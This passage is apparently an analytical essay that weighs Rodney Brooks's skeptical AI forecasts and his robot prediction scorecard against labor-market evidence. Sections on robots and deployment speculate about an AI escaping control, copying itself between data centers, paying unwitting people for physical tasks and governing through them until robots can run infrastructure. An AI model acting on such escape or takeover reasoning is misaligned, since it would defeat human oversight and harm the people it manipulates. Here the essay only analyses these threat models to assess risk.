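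A closely related error comes from what Minsky called suitcase words, which pack many meanings together. Learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune, but English uses "learn" for both, so people who read that a machine has "learned" something imagine it learning as they would. Brooks lists 22 verbs that cause this confusion, including "plan", "reason", "understand" and "intend". He wrote that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had no idea what a game was and couldn't have adapted to a small change in the rules as a good human player would.

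Brooks thinks suitcase words mainly make AGI and the Singularity seem closer than they are. They may matter more for the claim about control, since people who argue that a machine would "want" to survive or "intend" to deceive are using suitcase words. But a machine described in loose terms could still be harmful, just as a program beat Lee Sedol in four games out of five without, in Brooks's view, playing as a person does.

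Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer at Berkeley, also objects to the terms. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term and that it had been obvious the name "artificial intelligence" would create hysteria. He also said that many of the young people at AI companies who talk about such things are naive 25-year-olds who do no engineering. That may be true of some of them, but it is only a reason to doubt the people making the forecasts. Superintelligence has a definition that a machine could meet, regardless of how fiction has used the word.

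### Whether growth will stop in time

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period. Brooks gives three reasons seemingly exponential growth may not last: it can run into a physical limit, customers can stop wanting more, or it may never have been exponential.

He illustrates the second reason with figures he once used to impress the sponsors of his MIT laboratory. A $400 iPod had 10 gigabytes of memory in 2003, and the memory doubled every year, reaching 160 gigabytes in 2007. Brooks's MIT Technology Review column *The Other Exponentials* (2004) gives the first two figures. Ten more doublings would have given an iPod about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Once an iPod could hold any reasonable person's whole music collection, there was little demand for more memory.

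For AI, Brooks relied on the third reason. He wrote that deep learning had taken 30 years to develop and that its sudden success was "an isolated event". More might come, but no law determined how often. A month earlier, he had written that AI was in a bubble, which would deflate before too long if it didn't burst.

People who took this to mean that progress would stall were wrong. The key paper behind large language models had already appeared in June 2017, as Brooks later pointed out. Companies built larger models on its design, and the models kept improving. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, from November 2026, Brooks grants that today's learning methods are having "tremendous success after success".

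Brooks still thinks they may lose momentum, and compares them to steam power. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines from 1712, later powered factories, carried cargo across oceans at a profit from about 1838, and generated electricity from 1884. Around 1900, he writes, steam stopped being the best solution to new problems, and the makers of cars and airplanes used other engines.

The history of steam is a good reason to doubt that today's methods will last forever, but steam had almost 200 years to transform the world first. Existential risk depends on how far AI gets before it slows down. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that some dangerous ability doubles every year and becomes a threat at 30 times its present level. It would reach that level in about five years, so a limit reached in the tenth year would come too late to prevent the threat.

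Brooks's own favorite example shows that the warning is an unreliable guide to dates. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted, from four data points, that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. The doubling slowed somewhat but continued for about 50 years. Someone with Brooks's list in 1965 would have suspected Moore's forecast. Brooks says he can always find two, three or four of the seven errors in pundits' arguments about AI, but this is weaker evidence against those arguments if he could also find the errors in forecasts that came true.

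In November Brooks asked how far current techniques could go and answered, "We do not know." That answer is hard to reconcile with confidence that superintelligence is decades away. His confidence must depend on another claim in the same essay, that new technologies take decades of sustained work to become practical. If today's methods aren't enough to reach superintelligence, their replacements should take decades too, unless someone has already spent that time developing one in obscurity, as happened with deep learning. Brooks doesn't say how likely today's methods are to be enough.

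### Hollywood scenarios

Brooks thinks that pessimists about AI make the same mistake as the screenwriters of *Blade Runner*, who add one astonishing machine to a world that has otherwise barely changed. In the film, a detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot almost indistinguishable from a woman. Brooks expects people to have had plenty of experience with lesser machines before anyone builds a superintelligence. Merely annoying machines would come first, then "really grumpy" ones, then belligerent ones, and only then murderous ones. People would adjust both the machines and the world along the way.

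This point gives a reason to think that some of the claims are false, which the errors about magic and suitcase words do not. If smaller problems come first, people can learn to control AI by trial and error, so a catastrophe is less likely and a ban now would be premature. Events have partly supported Brooks. Before anyone had built a superintelligence, chatbots made things up and flattered their users, and in 2026 AI agents hacked real companies without doing enormous harm.

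But his series of bad tempers applies to a machine that hates people, while one that doesn't care about them might seem pleasant until they get in its way. Warnings also help only if companies respond to them, and Tegmark doubts that companies in a race will. The silliness of the films hardly matters, since Hollywood has also made ridiculous films about asteroids, which do sometimes hit the Earth.

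### The speed of deployment and the four time scales

The last error is to overestimate how quickly people adopt new technology. Brooks knows a lot about this from selling robots. The US Air Force still flies a version of the B-52 bomber that dates from 1961, and he has seen factory computers running Windows 3.0, which came out in 1990. Even new factories use programmable logic controllers, which date from 1968. These replaced electromechanical relays, but engineers still program them as though they were relays. Changing the flow of information in a factory takes consultants and tradespeople weeks. Brooks therefore called the paper-clip machine "a nutty fantasy", since there would be people in the loop "worrying about physical wiring for decades to come".

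If he is right, an AI that needs factories and robots can't quickly cause the most harm it is capable of. That is a reason to doubt that a loss of control in the next few years would end in extinction, whatever one thinks of the forecasters.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks developed a general account from this error. He gave rough figures for the four speeds he had distinguished in January.

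| Process | How long Brooks thinks it takes | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| A research idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, from the first model of a neuron in 1943 to the breakthrough in labeling images in 2012 |
| Hype builds | Very little time | Advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco buses, absent in mid-2025 and on most buses a year later |
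| A finished product spreads at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991, which Microsoft adopted in 2012 |
| The economy changes shape | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Home electrification and shipping containers |

In 1985 he published a method that lets a robot correct its map when it recognizes a place it has already visited. He writes in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that hundreds of people then worked on the problem, and that the work took 30 years to start becoming practical. He advises readers to "just laugh" if someone with a barely working laboratory demonstration says it will change the world in two years.

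A reader of the August essay asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, so that something that once took 20 to 50 years might now take ten. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake and that the reader wanted to be among the chosen. His examples make a strong case that such changes have usually been slow, but he answered the question by diagnosing the reader's motives and offered no evidence about whether adoption had sped up.

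Brooks also writes that once an idea works in the laboratory, there is often a gold rush in which major improvements arrive every six months or so and "it feels like the ground is shaking". This matters for existential risk because Tegmark fears a system that emerges from a laboratory during such a period. Brooks can say that the system won't reshape the economy for decades, but he has no comparable reason to think that nobody will build it.

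### Whether software has to wait

Brooks grants that copying software costs nothing. He thinks new software still takes 20 years or more to spread because many businesses wait to see how it works for others, and many people don't want to change how they work. His example of Microsoft adopting Linux is odd evidence for this, because Microsoft sold the main competing system and was one of the companies least likely to adopt it.

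ChatGPT is a closer comparison. It had roughly 100 million users about two months after its release in November 2022. Those users already had phones, browsers and internet connections, so they needed no new hardware. Brooks had noticed the same thing in 2017, when he wrote that Facebook could release new features almost hourly.

Brooks's estimate may hold up here, because trying a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a bank's procedures around one. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that the world is not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job or of replacing scientists with AI programs. People still work as programmers and scientists. But jobs can survive for years after machines can do most of their tasks, so a forecast about jobs can be right even if machines improve much faster than the forecast implies.

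An AI that has escaped control can spread without anyone adopting it. In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, most of those vulnerable to it, in roughly ten minutes, and none of their owners had decided to use it. A large language model is much bigger and needs expensive hardware, so it couldn't spread nearly as easily, but it could still move between data centers. Brooks himself says that one copy of a program can become thousands without much of a supply chain "if the machines already exist".

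His argument about wiring is much stronger against the next step, in which an escaped AI would have to take over the power stations and chip factories that keep it running. It couldn't do this quickly, because people operate them with decades-old equipment. The AI would depend on those people for a long time, and during that time they could shut it down if they noticed it and could agree to act.

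## Robots and the record of Brooks's dated predictions

An escaped AI would depend on people until robots could do their manual work, and Brooks has given dates for when that might happen. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to review it every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He wrote that he wanted to be held to his predictions, and very few people who talk confidently about the future of AI have made themselves accountable in this way.

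### The rules of the scorecard

Brooks dates his predictions in three ways. "NET 2030" means that an event will happen no earlier than 2030, "BY 2030" means that it will happen by then, and "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means that it won't happen before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date. Brooks never changes the original wording or dates. When a prediction's year arrives, he marks it as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. As he explained in an earlier review, a NET 2019 prediction is accurate if the event did not happen before 2019. It remains accurate even if the event never happens.

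In January 2025 Brooks added a category he calls "hemming and hawing" for achievements that seem to have come much sooner than he predicted but rely on human help the companies don't advertise. His main example, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), is the robotaxi company Waymo. Its passengers see no driver, but remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

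Brooks predicted in 2018 that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked before 2032, even within part of a major American city. A passenger in San Francisco would probably say that Waymo already does this. The new category gives Brooks a reason not to count the prediction as a miss. He has a point, because companies had promised cars that drove themselves, and the cost of the human help affects whether the service can ever make money. But he invented the category seven years after making his predictions, and he alone decides when to use it.

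### Hits, misses and open predictions

The table gives Brooks's main predictions about AI and robots, with his own assessments from January and July 2026.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Accurate: large language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns | Laboratory NET 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic |
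| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | Accurate: no plausible demonstration yet |
| A robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | NET 2028 | Accurate, settled early |
| A robot that can get around almost any American home | Laboratory NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No laboratory demonstration yet; products open |
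| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
| An AI system with a continuous existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people's | NIML | Open |

In July, Brooks settled seven predictions early across his three subjects because he thought nothing could now change their outcomes. Nineteen remain, seven of them about AI and robotics, and none comes due before 2030.

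Brooks judged his prediction about a conversational agent strictly, writing in January that language models still had no proper memory of past events and would need some extra mechanism for it. Several chatbots could already look up a user's earlier conversations by then, so a more generous judge might have counted the prediction as correct.

Brooks graded himself much more leniently on the "next big thing". He had predicted something *beyond* deep learning, but large language models are deep learning. He writes in the January review that they are built on the same kind of network, with many more layers. He could have put the prediction in the hemming-and-hawing category, since what arrived did not quite match it.

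Brooks was right that something big would turn up in those years, but he did not recognize it when it came. At the start of 2023, about a month after ChatGPT's release, he thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He wrote that language models "may find a niche" but that their novelty would wear off, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023).

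He has also relaxed his definition of a driverless taxi, which makes one of his predictions easier to disprove. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He originally meant cars with no remote help, but in July he decided to count services like Waymo's. The change makes little difference, since Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten in 2026.

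In the same review, Brooks wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated such a robot even in a laboratory. This reverses his own rule, since only an early arrival can break a "no earlier than" (NET) prediction, and slow progress makes it safer. He seems to treat the dates partly as forecasts of when things will happen. By that standard he has often been too optimistic, as he says himself, but he marks the same predictions as accurate on his scorecard.

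The biggest surprise Brooks admits to was how quickly SpaceX increased launches of its Falcon 9 rocket. The company had launched it 46 times when he wrote the 2018 list and 582 times by January 2026, which he calls a very high growth rate for any complex technology. This shows that complicated hardware can sometimes spread faster than an experienced skeptic expects, though one rocket doesn't refute his view that new technology spreads slowly.

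### What a correct NET prediction proves

Someone who put NET 2050 on every invention he could think of would have a perfect record so far. A correct NET prediction is therefore impressive only if other people gave the event a good chance of happening sooner.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a person who expects fast progress gave a 40% chance that a home-navigating robot would exist by a certain date, and Brooks gave a 2% chance. The date passes and no such robot exists. The first person had given this outcome a 60% chance and Brooks had given it 98%, so the odds shift toward Brooks's view by a factor of 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6. Somebody who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Brooks's view about a 62% chance of being right.

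If the robot had appeared, the odds would have shifted against Brooks by a factor of 20 (0.40/0.02). One such failure would cancel about six successes, so he takes a real risk with each prediction. Five independent successes would shift the odds in his favor by a factor of about 12. But his robot predictions aren't independent. Robots that deliver packages, bathe the elderly and tidy homes all need good hands and good balance, so a lack of progress on those two problems could account for all the successes.

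The comparison also depends on whose forecasts Brooks's are compared with. Someone who expects superintelligent software soon but clumsy robots for years might have given the home robot only a 5% chance. Its absence would then favor Brooks by a factor of 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, which is negligible. His record on robots is good evidence against the people who run humanoid robot companies, but much weaker evidence against Tegmark, who fears a system that could emerge inside a data center.

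### Why Brooks expects robots to stay clumsy

Brooks published five more predictions on March 26, 2025, all for the period up to January 1, 2036. He listed them in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*:

- Successful quantum computers will imitate particular physical systems directly instead of running general programs.
- Waymo and its rival Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and the key measure will be how often humans have to intervene.
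- Researchers will find several promising replacements for today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner.
- Developers will have to keep language models boxed in.
- The dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands", and walking humanoids will stay too unsafe for people to be near them unless someone invents new mechanical systems.

He defended the last prediction at length in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). Tesla and Figure, which both make humanoid robots, planned to train them on videos of people using their hands. They hoped to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labeling and language models, in which a system learns most things from enormous amounts of data.

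Brooks argues that engineers did more of the work in those cases than people remember. Before a speech system learns anything, they cut the recording into slices of perhaps 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands. They gave image systems a structure based on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, so that a system recognizes an object anywhere in a picture. They break text into words and parts of words before a language model processes it. In each case they could build on older technology for recording and sending sounds, pictures or language. Nobody has a comparable technology for touch, so engineers can't easily record, store or replay it.

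People rely on touch more than they notice. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were anesthetized, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long, even though she could see them and still had feeling in the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, and video doesn't record what they sense.

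Brooks also thinks the companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. They usually train a robot to choose each action directly from what its sensors detect at that moment. People often seem to follow a plan instead, and use touch to adjust it as they go.

The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that the woman had learned to light matches with working fingertips, and a machine that never had any might learn to do it some other way. Another reader reminded him that skeptics had once thought machines could never master language without experiencing the things that words refer to. Brooks grants in the essay that the success of language models surprised him too. But the same reader noted that language models could learn from the text on the internet, while nothing similar exists for skilled hands. This lack of data is probably the best reason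 to expect robots to lag behind software, though companies could slowly fix it by collecting the data. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has started doing so, using a glove with a robot hand attached. A person wears the glove to do a task, and touch sensors on the robot hand record what happens.

Most humanoid robots keep their balance while walking by using powerful motors to correct every wobble. If one falls anyway, its metal legs can swing out hard enough to injure someone. The danger increases with size. Mass grows with the cube of height, so a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, and Brooks reckons that it needs at least eight times the energy to keep its balance. He advises people to stay three meters away from a full-size walking robot, and stopped going near one model after it fell when he was too close.

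Brooks has a commercial interest in this argument. His company Robust.AI sells wheeled robots to warehouses, and investors who expect humanoids to take over most jobs within two years have asked him why he bothers. He also knows the subject well, having built humanoid robots since 1992 and sold thousands of them to factories.

### What robots could do in 2026

On July 30, 2026, Google DeepMind introduced an AI model that can control a humanoid's whole body, from its feet to a five-fingered hand. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) acknowledged that the robots still needed to become faster and more precise. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's success rates. The Apollo humanoid picked things up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. It closed a ziplock bag in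 40% of attempts, tied a trash bag in 44%, and completed a dustpan task in 32%.

The model could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time. Screwing a bulb in is harder because the threads have to line up, which people do mostly by feel, so the result fits Brooks's argument. The model also did fairly well on a different robot with simple two-fingered grippers, succeeding 74.2% of the time at picking things up and putting them down. Brooks has long thought that specialized grippers would be more useful than imitations of the human hand.

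DeepMind improved on these results within 15 weeks. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) presented the next version on November 10 as the company's most capable model of this type. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette. Its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline's, depending on the task, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If July's model was the baseline, the largest of these gains, a doubling, would raise the success rate on the ziplock bag task to only 80%.

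The company also put Apollo to work on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. In January Brooks had complained that humanoid companies hadn't demonstrated any practical work, and this looks like practical work. But 凤凰网 points out that DeepMind didn't publish the number of trials, how long they lasted or how fast the robot had to work. If the 96% applies to each bracket separately, the robot would fill a ten-bracket container correctly only about 66% of the time (0.96^10 ≈ 0.66).

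None of this settles his prediction for 2036, and it isn't clear what would. Brooks said in January that robots in actual use might become much more dexterous and still be "pathetic" compared with people. Even if a robot could do most factory jobs before 2036, he could still say he had been right. His colleague Benjie Holson has proposed a better test, a list of 15 chores that any eight-year-old can do. For example, a robot has to hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and clean peanut butter off its own hand.

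### Whether a dangerous AI needs a body

In the essay on dexterity, Brooks quotes a 1948 paper by the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Turing thought a machine might have to roam the countryside to learn about the world, and warned that "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious". Engineers later found that they could train machines on text instead. The most capable AI systems have no bodies, and the agents that broke into companies' computers in 2026 did so without them.

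An AI doesn't need a body to escape control either, and it could then pay people to do physical tasks. Waymo's cars can't close their own doors, so Waymo pays people $20 to close them. Someone could deliver a package or mix chemicals for a stranger without knowing the purpose. Human rulers have always relied on other people to carry out their orders, so even a dictator doesn't need to be physically strong.

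Robots matter much more for what happens afterward, because an AI that planned ahead would keep people alive until robots could run its power stations and chip factories. If Brooks is right about robot hands, it would have to wait until well after 2036. That would make such an AI less likely to cause human extinction in the next ten years.

It offers no protection against a reckless AI, which might help to start a pandemic without planning for who would keep the power on afterwards. It doesn't rule out permanent disempowerment either. An AI that governed through people would have reason to keep them alive and working, and it would need their labor more if its robots were poor.

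AI might also shorten the wait by speeding up research on robots. DeepMind's progress between July and November shows how quickly the software can improve. Brooks thinks the hardest remaining problems involve materials, mechanical design and the sense of touch, so solving them would require building and testing hardware. An AI would also need factories to make an army of robots. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Google supplies the software but not the machines, many of which come from China, and that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots.

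People could also misuse better robots. Alongside its November model, DeepMind released a test of several hundred harmful requests that look like ordinary ones. The robot planning model it introduced in July resisted 82% of them, while Gemini 4 Argon, a newer general-purpose model, resisted 99.5%.

An AI that relied on people could also fail if they stopped helping. Waymo had this problem on December 20, 2025, when the power went out in much of San Francisco. Its cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but they sent remote staff so many requests to confirm that it was safe to go that the staff couldn't keep up. Brooks describes intersections full of stationary Waymos. Unlike Waymo's staff, someone who takes a job over the internet may not know that a machine is paying them, and so may have no reason to refuse.

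## Automation, augmentation and the creation of new work

Waymo pays people to close the doors of its driverless taxis, a job that didn't exist before the taxis did. Economists use the term "new work" for paid tasks and job specialties that did not exist before. New work is the main reason many economists don't expect machines to leave everyone unemployed. This job also shows that new work can be poor work, since anyone can do it and Waymo will stop paying for it once its cars have better doors.

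Autor and Acemoglu have done much of the leading research on how machines take over work and where new work comes from. In their theoretical work, they usually assume that people will keep an advantage over machines in some tasks worth paying for. That assumption will fail if Tegmark is right about superintelligence.

### The task model, step by step

A task is a unit of work within a job, such as checking an invoice or calming an angry customer. Autor told the podcast Social Science Bites that a job is "a constellation of different tasks", and that technology mostly displaces or creates tasks instead of eliminating whole jobs. Automation transfers a task from people to machines. Augmentation gives a worker a tool that makes her skill more productive or lets her apply it to new tasks.

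Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used this approach in 2003 to explain what computers had done to American jobs. They reasoned that programmers could automate a task only if somebody could write down its rules. Computers therefore replaced people at routine tasks such as record-keeping, and made them more productive at tasks that required judgment or persuasion. This helped explain why middle-wage clerical and factory jobs were disappearing.

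Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, an economist now at Yale, later worked out when automation raises or lowers the demand for labor. In a simple example, an economy has 100 tasks that each account for an equal share of spending. People do 60 of them, so workers receive 60% of national income and the owners of machines 40%.

Companies then automate ten of the 60 tasks that people do. Workers' share of output drops from 60% to 50%, so their total pay would fall by a sixth if output stayed the same. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this displacement. But companies automate to save money, so goods get cheaper and people buy more of them, which raises demand for the 50 tasks that people still do. Total pay returns to its old level only if output grows by 20%, because 50% of 120 is 60. Automation therefore hurts workers most when it saves little money.

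New tasks can restore people's share of output. If companies replace ten tasks that machines did with ten new ones that people do better, people are back to 60 tasks in 100 and earn 60% of a larger output. This is not guaranteed, since companies could automate ten tasks a year and invent only three.

### What happened to bookkeepers

In 1980, bookkeepers and accounting clerks spent much of their time recording transactions, reconciling bank statements and compiling tables. Computers then took over a lot of that work. Cheaper bookkeeping should have led businesses to want more of it, and clerks could spend more time on problems that software couldn't solve. Even so, Autor and Thompson (2025) estimate in *Expertise* that the number of clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018. But their average hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17.

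The standard task model doesn't explain this well, because stock and inventory clerks also lost many routine tasks but had the opposite outcome. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Neil Thompson, who also works at MIT, argue that automation's effect on an occupation depends on which tasks it removes. Computers took over the easier part of the accounting clerk's job. The remaining work needed more training, so fewer people qualified for it and those who did could earn more. For stock clerks, computers took over the harder part, such as working out prices, and left the counting and shelving. Almost anyone could do that, so more people entered the occupation and pay fell. The argument depends on each worker having to do all the tasks left in the job. If employers could hire one person to solve accounting problems and another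 to open envelopes, automating the second job wouldn't change who was qualified for the first.

Autor and Thompson tested the theory on 303 occupations by comparing official descriptions of their tasks from 1977 and 2018. They scored how much expertise each task needs by looking for words that are rare in ordinary English and belong to a predictable field, such as plumbing or ornithology. The scores could reflect jargon rather than difficulty, but they do predict which occupations pay more. Occupations that lost their inexpert tasks tended to gain pay and lose workers, while the reverse tended to happen in those that lost their expert tasks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because businesses eventually had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

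### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues measured how much new work has appeared in the United States since 1940. The Census Bureau keeps an index of tens of thousands of job titles, which its staff use to classify what people write on their forms. When the staff keep seeing a title that fits nowhere, managers decide whether to add it. They added airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970, artificial intelligence specialist in 2000 and sommelier in 2010. A title can be added long after the work begins. Orville and Wilbur Wright told the 1910 census that they were inventors of aeroplanes, 40 years before airplane designer was added.

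The team estimated that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles added since 1940, including 74% of professionals and 46% of production workers. These figures are approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. If 40% of an occupation's titles were new, the team assumed that 40% of its workers held them. In a check against 1940 data, the number of workers in new titles rose less than proportionally to the share of new titles, so 60% may be too high. The bureau also seldom removes old titles, so its index can't be used to measure how much work has disappeared.

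To find out where new work comes from, the researchers compared the text of every US utility patent issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers perform, and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produces. For example, a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing matched the work of mail handlers. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the services of beauty workers, and the title "fingernail technician" was added to the census index the next year. New job titles appeared mainly in occupations with a lot of augmentation, while automation reduced employment and didn't lead to new titles. The results were similar when the researchers considered only the later patents that followed from breakthroughs made 20 years earlier, which is decent evidence that the inventions caused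 the changes.

Before 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then it has gone mostly to well-paid professionals, and to a lesser extent to low-paid service workers. The team also found signs that since 1980 automation has been destroying demand for labor faster than before, while augmentation hasn't been creating it any faster. They warn that their measures aren't precise enough to settle this.

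The same four economists have since studied who gets new work, using people's own descriptions of their jobs. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that between 2011 and 2023, 18% of American workers had jobs introduced since 1970. These workers were younger and better educated than average, and earned more than similar people in older occupations. Their pay advantage shrank as other people learned the same skills, so workers as a group need a continuing supply of new work to keep it.

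### Robots and local employment

The best-known evidence that displacement can outweigh the creation of new work comes from factories. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied 722 US commuting zones, each roughly a city and the places from which people travel to work there, between 1990 and 2007. They had robot figures for 19 industries but not for each zone, so they estimated a zone's exposure from its mix of industries. Detroit was heavily exposed because carmakers used 38% of the country's industrial robots.

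One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The areas that later got the most robots had followed similar trends to other areas before 1990, which makes it less likely that they were already declining. Each robot replaced about 6.6 jobs locally but only 3.3 nationally, according to MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?*, because cheaper goods helped workers in other places. The national figure is less certain because it relies on a model of trade between areas, whereas the researchers could estimate local effects by comparing places such as Detroit with areas that had few robots.

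MIT Sloan puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs, which is small for a country of well over 100 million workers. Acemoglu said the results wouldn't support the view that robots will take all our jobs. They do show that the recovery in the task model can fail to reach the people who lost out. For example, a laid-off welder in Michigan gains very little from a new web design job in Seattle.

### Conclusions from before today's AI

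MIT set up a Task Force on the Work of the Future in 2018, which Autor co-chaired. Its final report, published in November 2020, concluded that technology was not leading to a jobless future and that its effects on work would be gradual. The task force was more concerned about the quality of jobs than about their number. American productivity had grown for decades while most workers' pay lagged behind, which the task force attributed to weak labor institutions and policy as well as to technology. The report came out two years before ChatGPT, so its conclusions were about much narrower AI than companies sell today.

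Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, then graduate students at MIT, ran one of the first experiments on ChatGPT and published it in *Science* in 2023. They gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks from their own fields, such as press releases and delicate emails. Half could use ChatGPT for the second task. Access to ChatGPT cut the time this group took by about 40%, and graders from the same professions rated the group's work about 18% higher. People who had done poorly on the first task gained the most, so the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed.

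The program mostly replaced the participants' effort instead of building on their skill, although the result resembles augmentation. Under Autor and Thompson's theory, people who trained to write press releases may also earn less if anyone can produce a decent one. The experiment couldn't test this because the participants' employers and customers had no time to react.

### The labor market in late 2026

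*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study by three Stanford researchers, uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly do or speed up.

The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, though, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. This left young people's employment in the more exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

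Employment of young workers seems to have fallen mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they fired them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly work alongside it. The researchers also found falling employment for young workers in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and faster growth for experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge from practice. These findings fit the task model well, but they also raise a problem for the future, because people get practice by starting in junior jobs.

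Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies. The evidence is good enough to take seriously, but not to estimate how much of the gap AI caused.

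The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out jobs that companies never advertised or didn't refill when someone left, where most of the effect appears to be, judging by the Stanford data. It could also include cuts that companies blamed on AI because that sounded better than poor sales. In a separate count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May but only 1,265 in October.

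Goldman also estimates that construction work connected with data centers is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. The layoffs can't simply be subtracted from this figure, because it is an estimate of extra employment at one time, while the layoff figure is a running total of announcements. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished. In June, Goldman estimated that the net effect in industries exposed to AI was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month.

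American payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, while HRD America reported unemployment of 4.0%. Hiring was weak, but this was far from mass unemployment. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg reports that Goldman expects companies to keep hiring and firing few people for another year. The bank thinks AI could eventually displace one worker in 11, and that companies will probably wait for a recession to make the cuts, as they have done with earlier automation (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If so, the low number of layoffs in 2026 is little reassurance that AI won't displace many workers later.

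### Where the economists disagree

Acemoglu finds the evidence of job losses less convincing than does Erik Brynjolfsson, a friend and former colleague who led the payroll study. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg in August that there was little sign of wide AI adoption outside coding, and that employment in customer service had barely changed in recent years. Goldman, however, lists customer service among the fields where AI is holding employment down. Both could be right if the number of customer service jobs is steady but would have grown without AI.

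Estimates of AI use differ for a similar reason. The Census Bureau's survey found that 25.0% of American workplaces use it. Autor, quoted in Conversable Economist (2026), thinks at least half of workers do, many without their employer's knowledge. An employee who secretly drafts emails with a chatbot counts as a user but hasn't changed how her company works. Acemoglu's doubts about that larger change underlie his small estimate of AI's effect on productivity.

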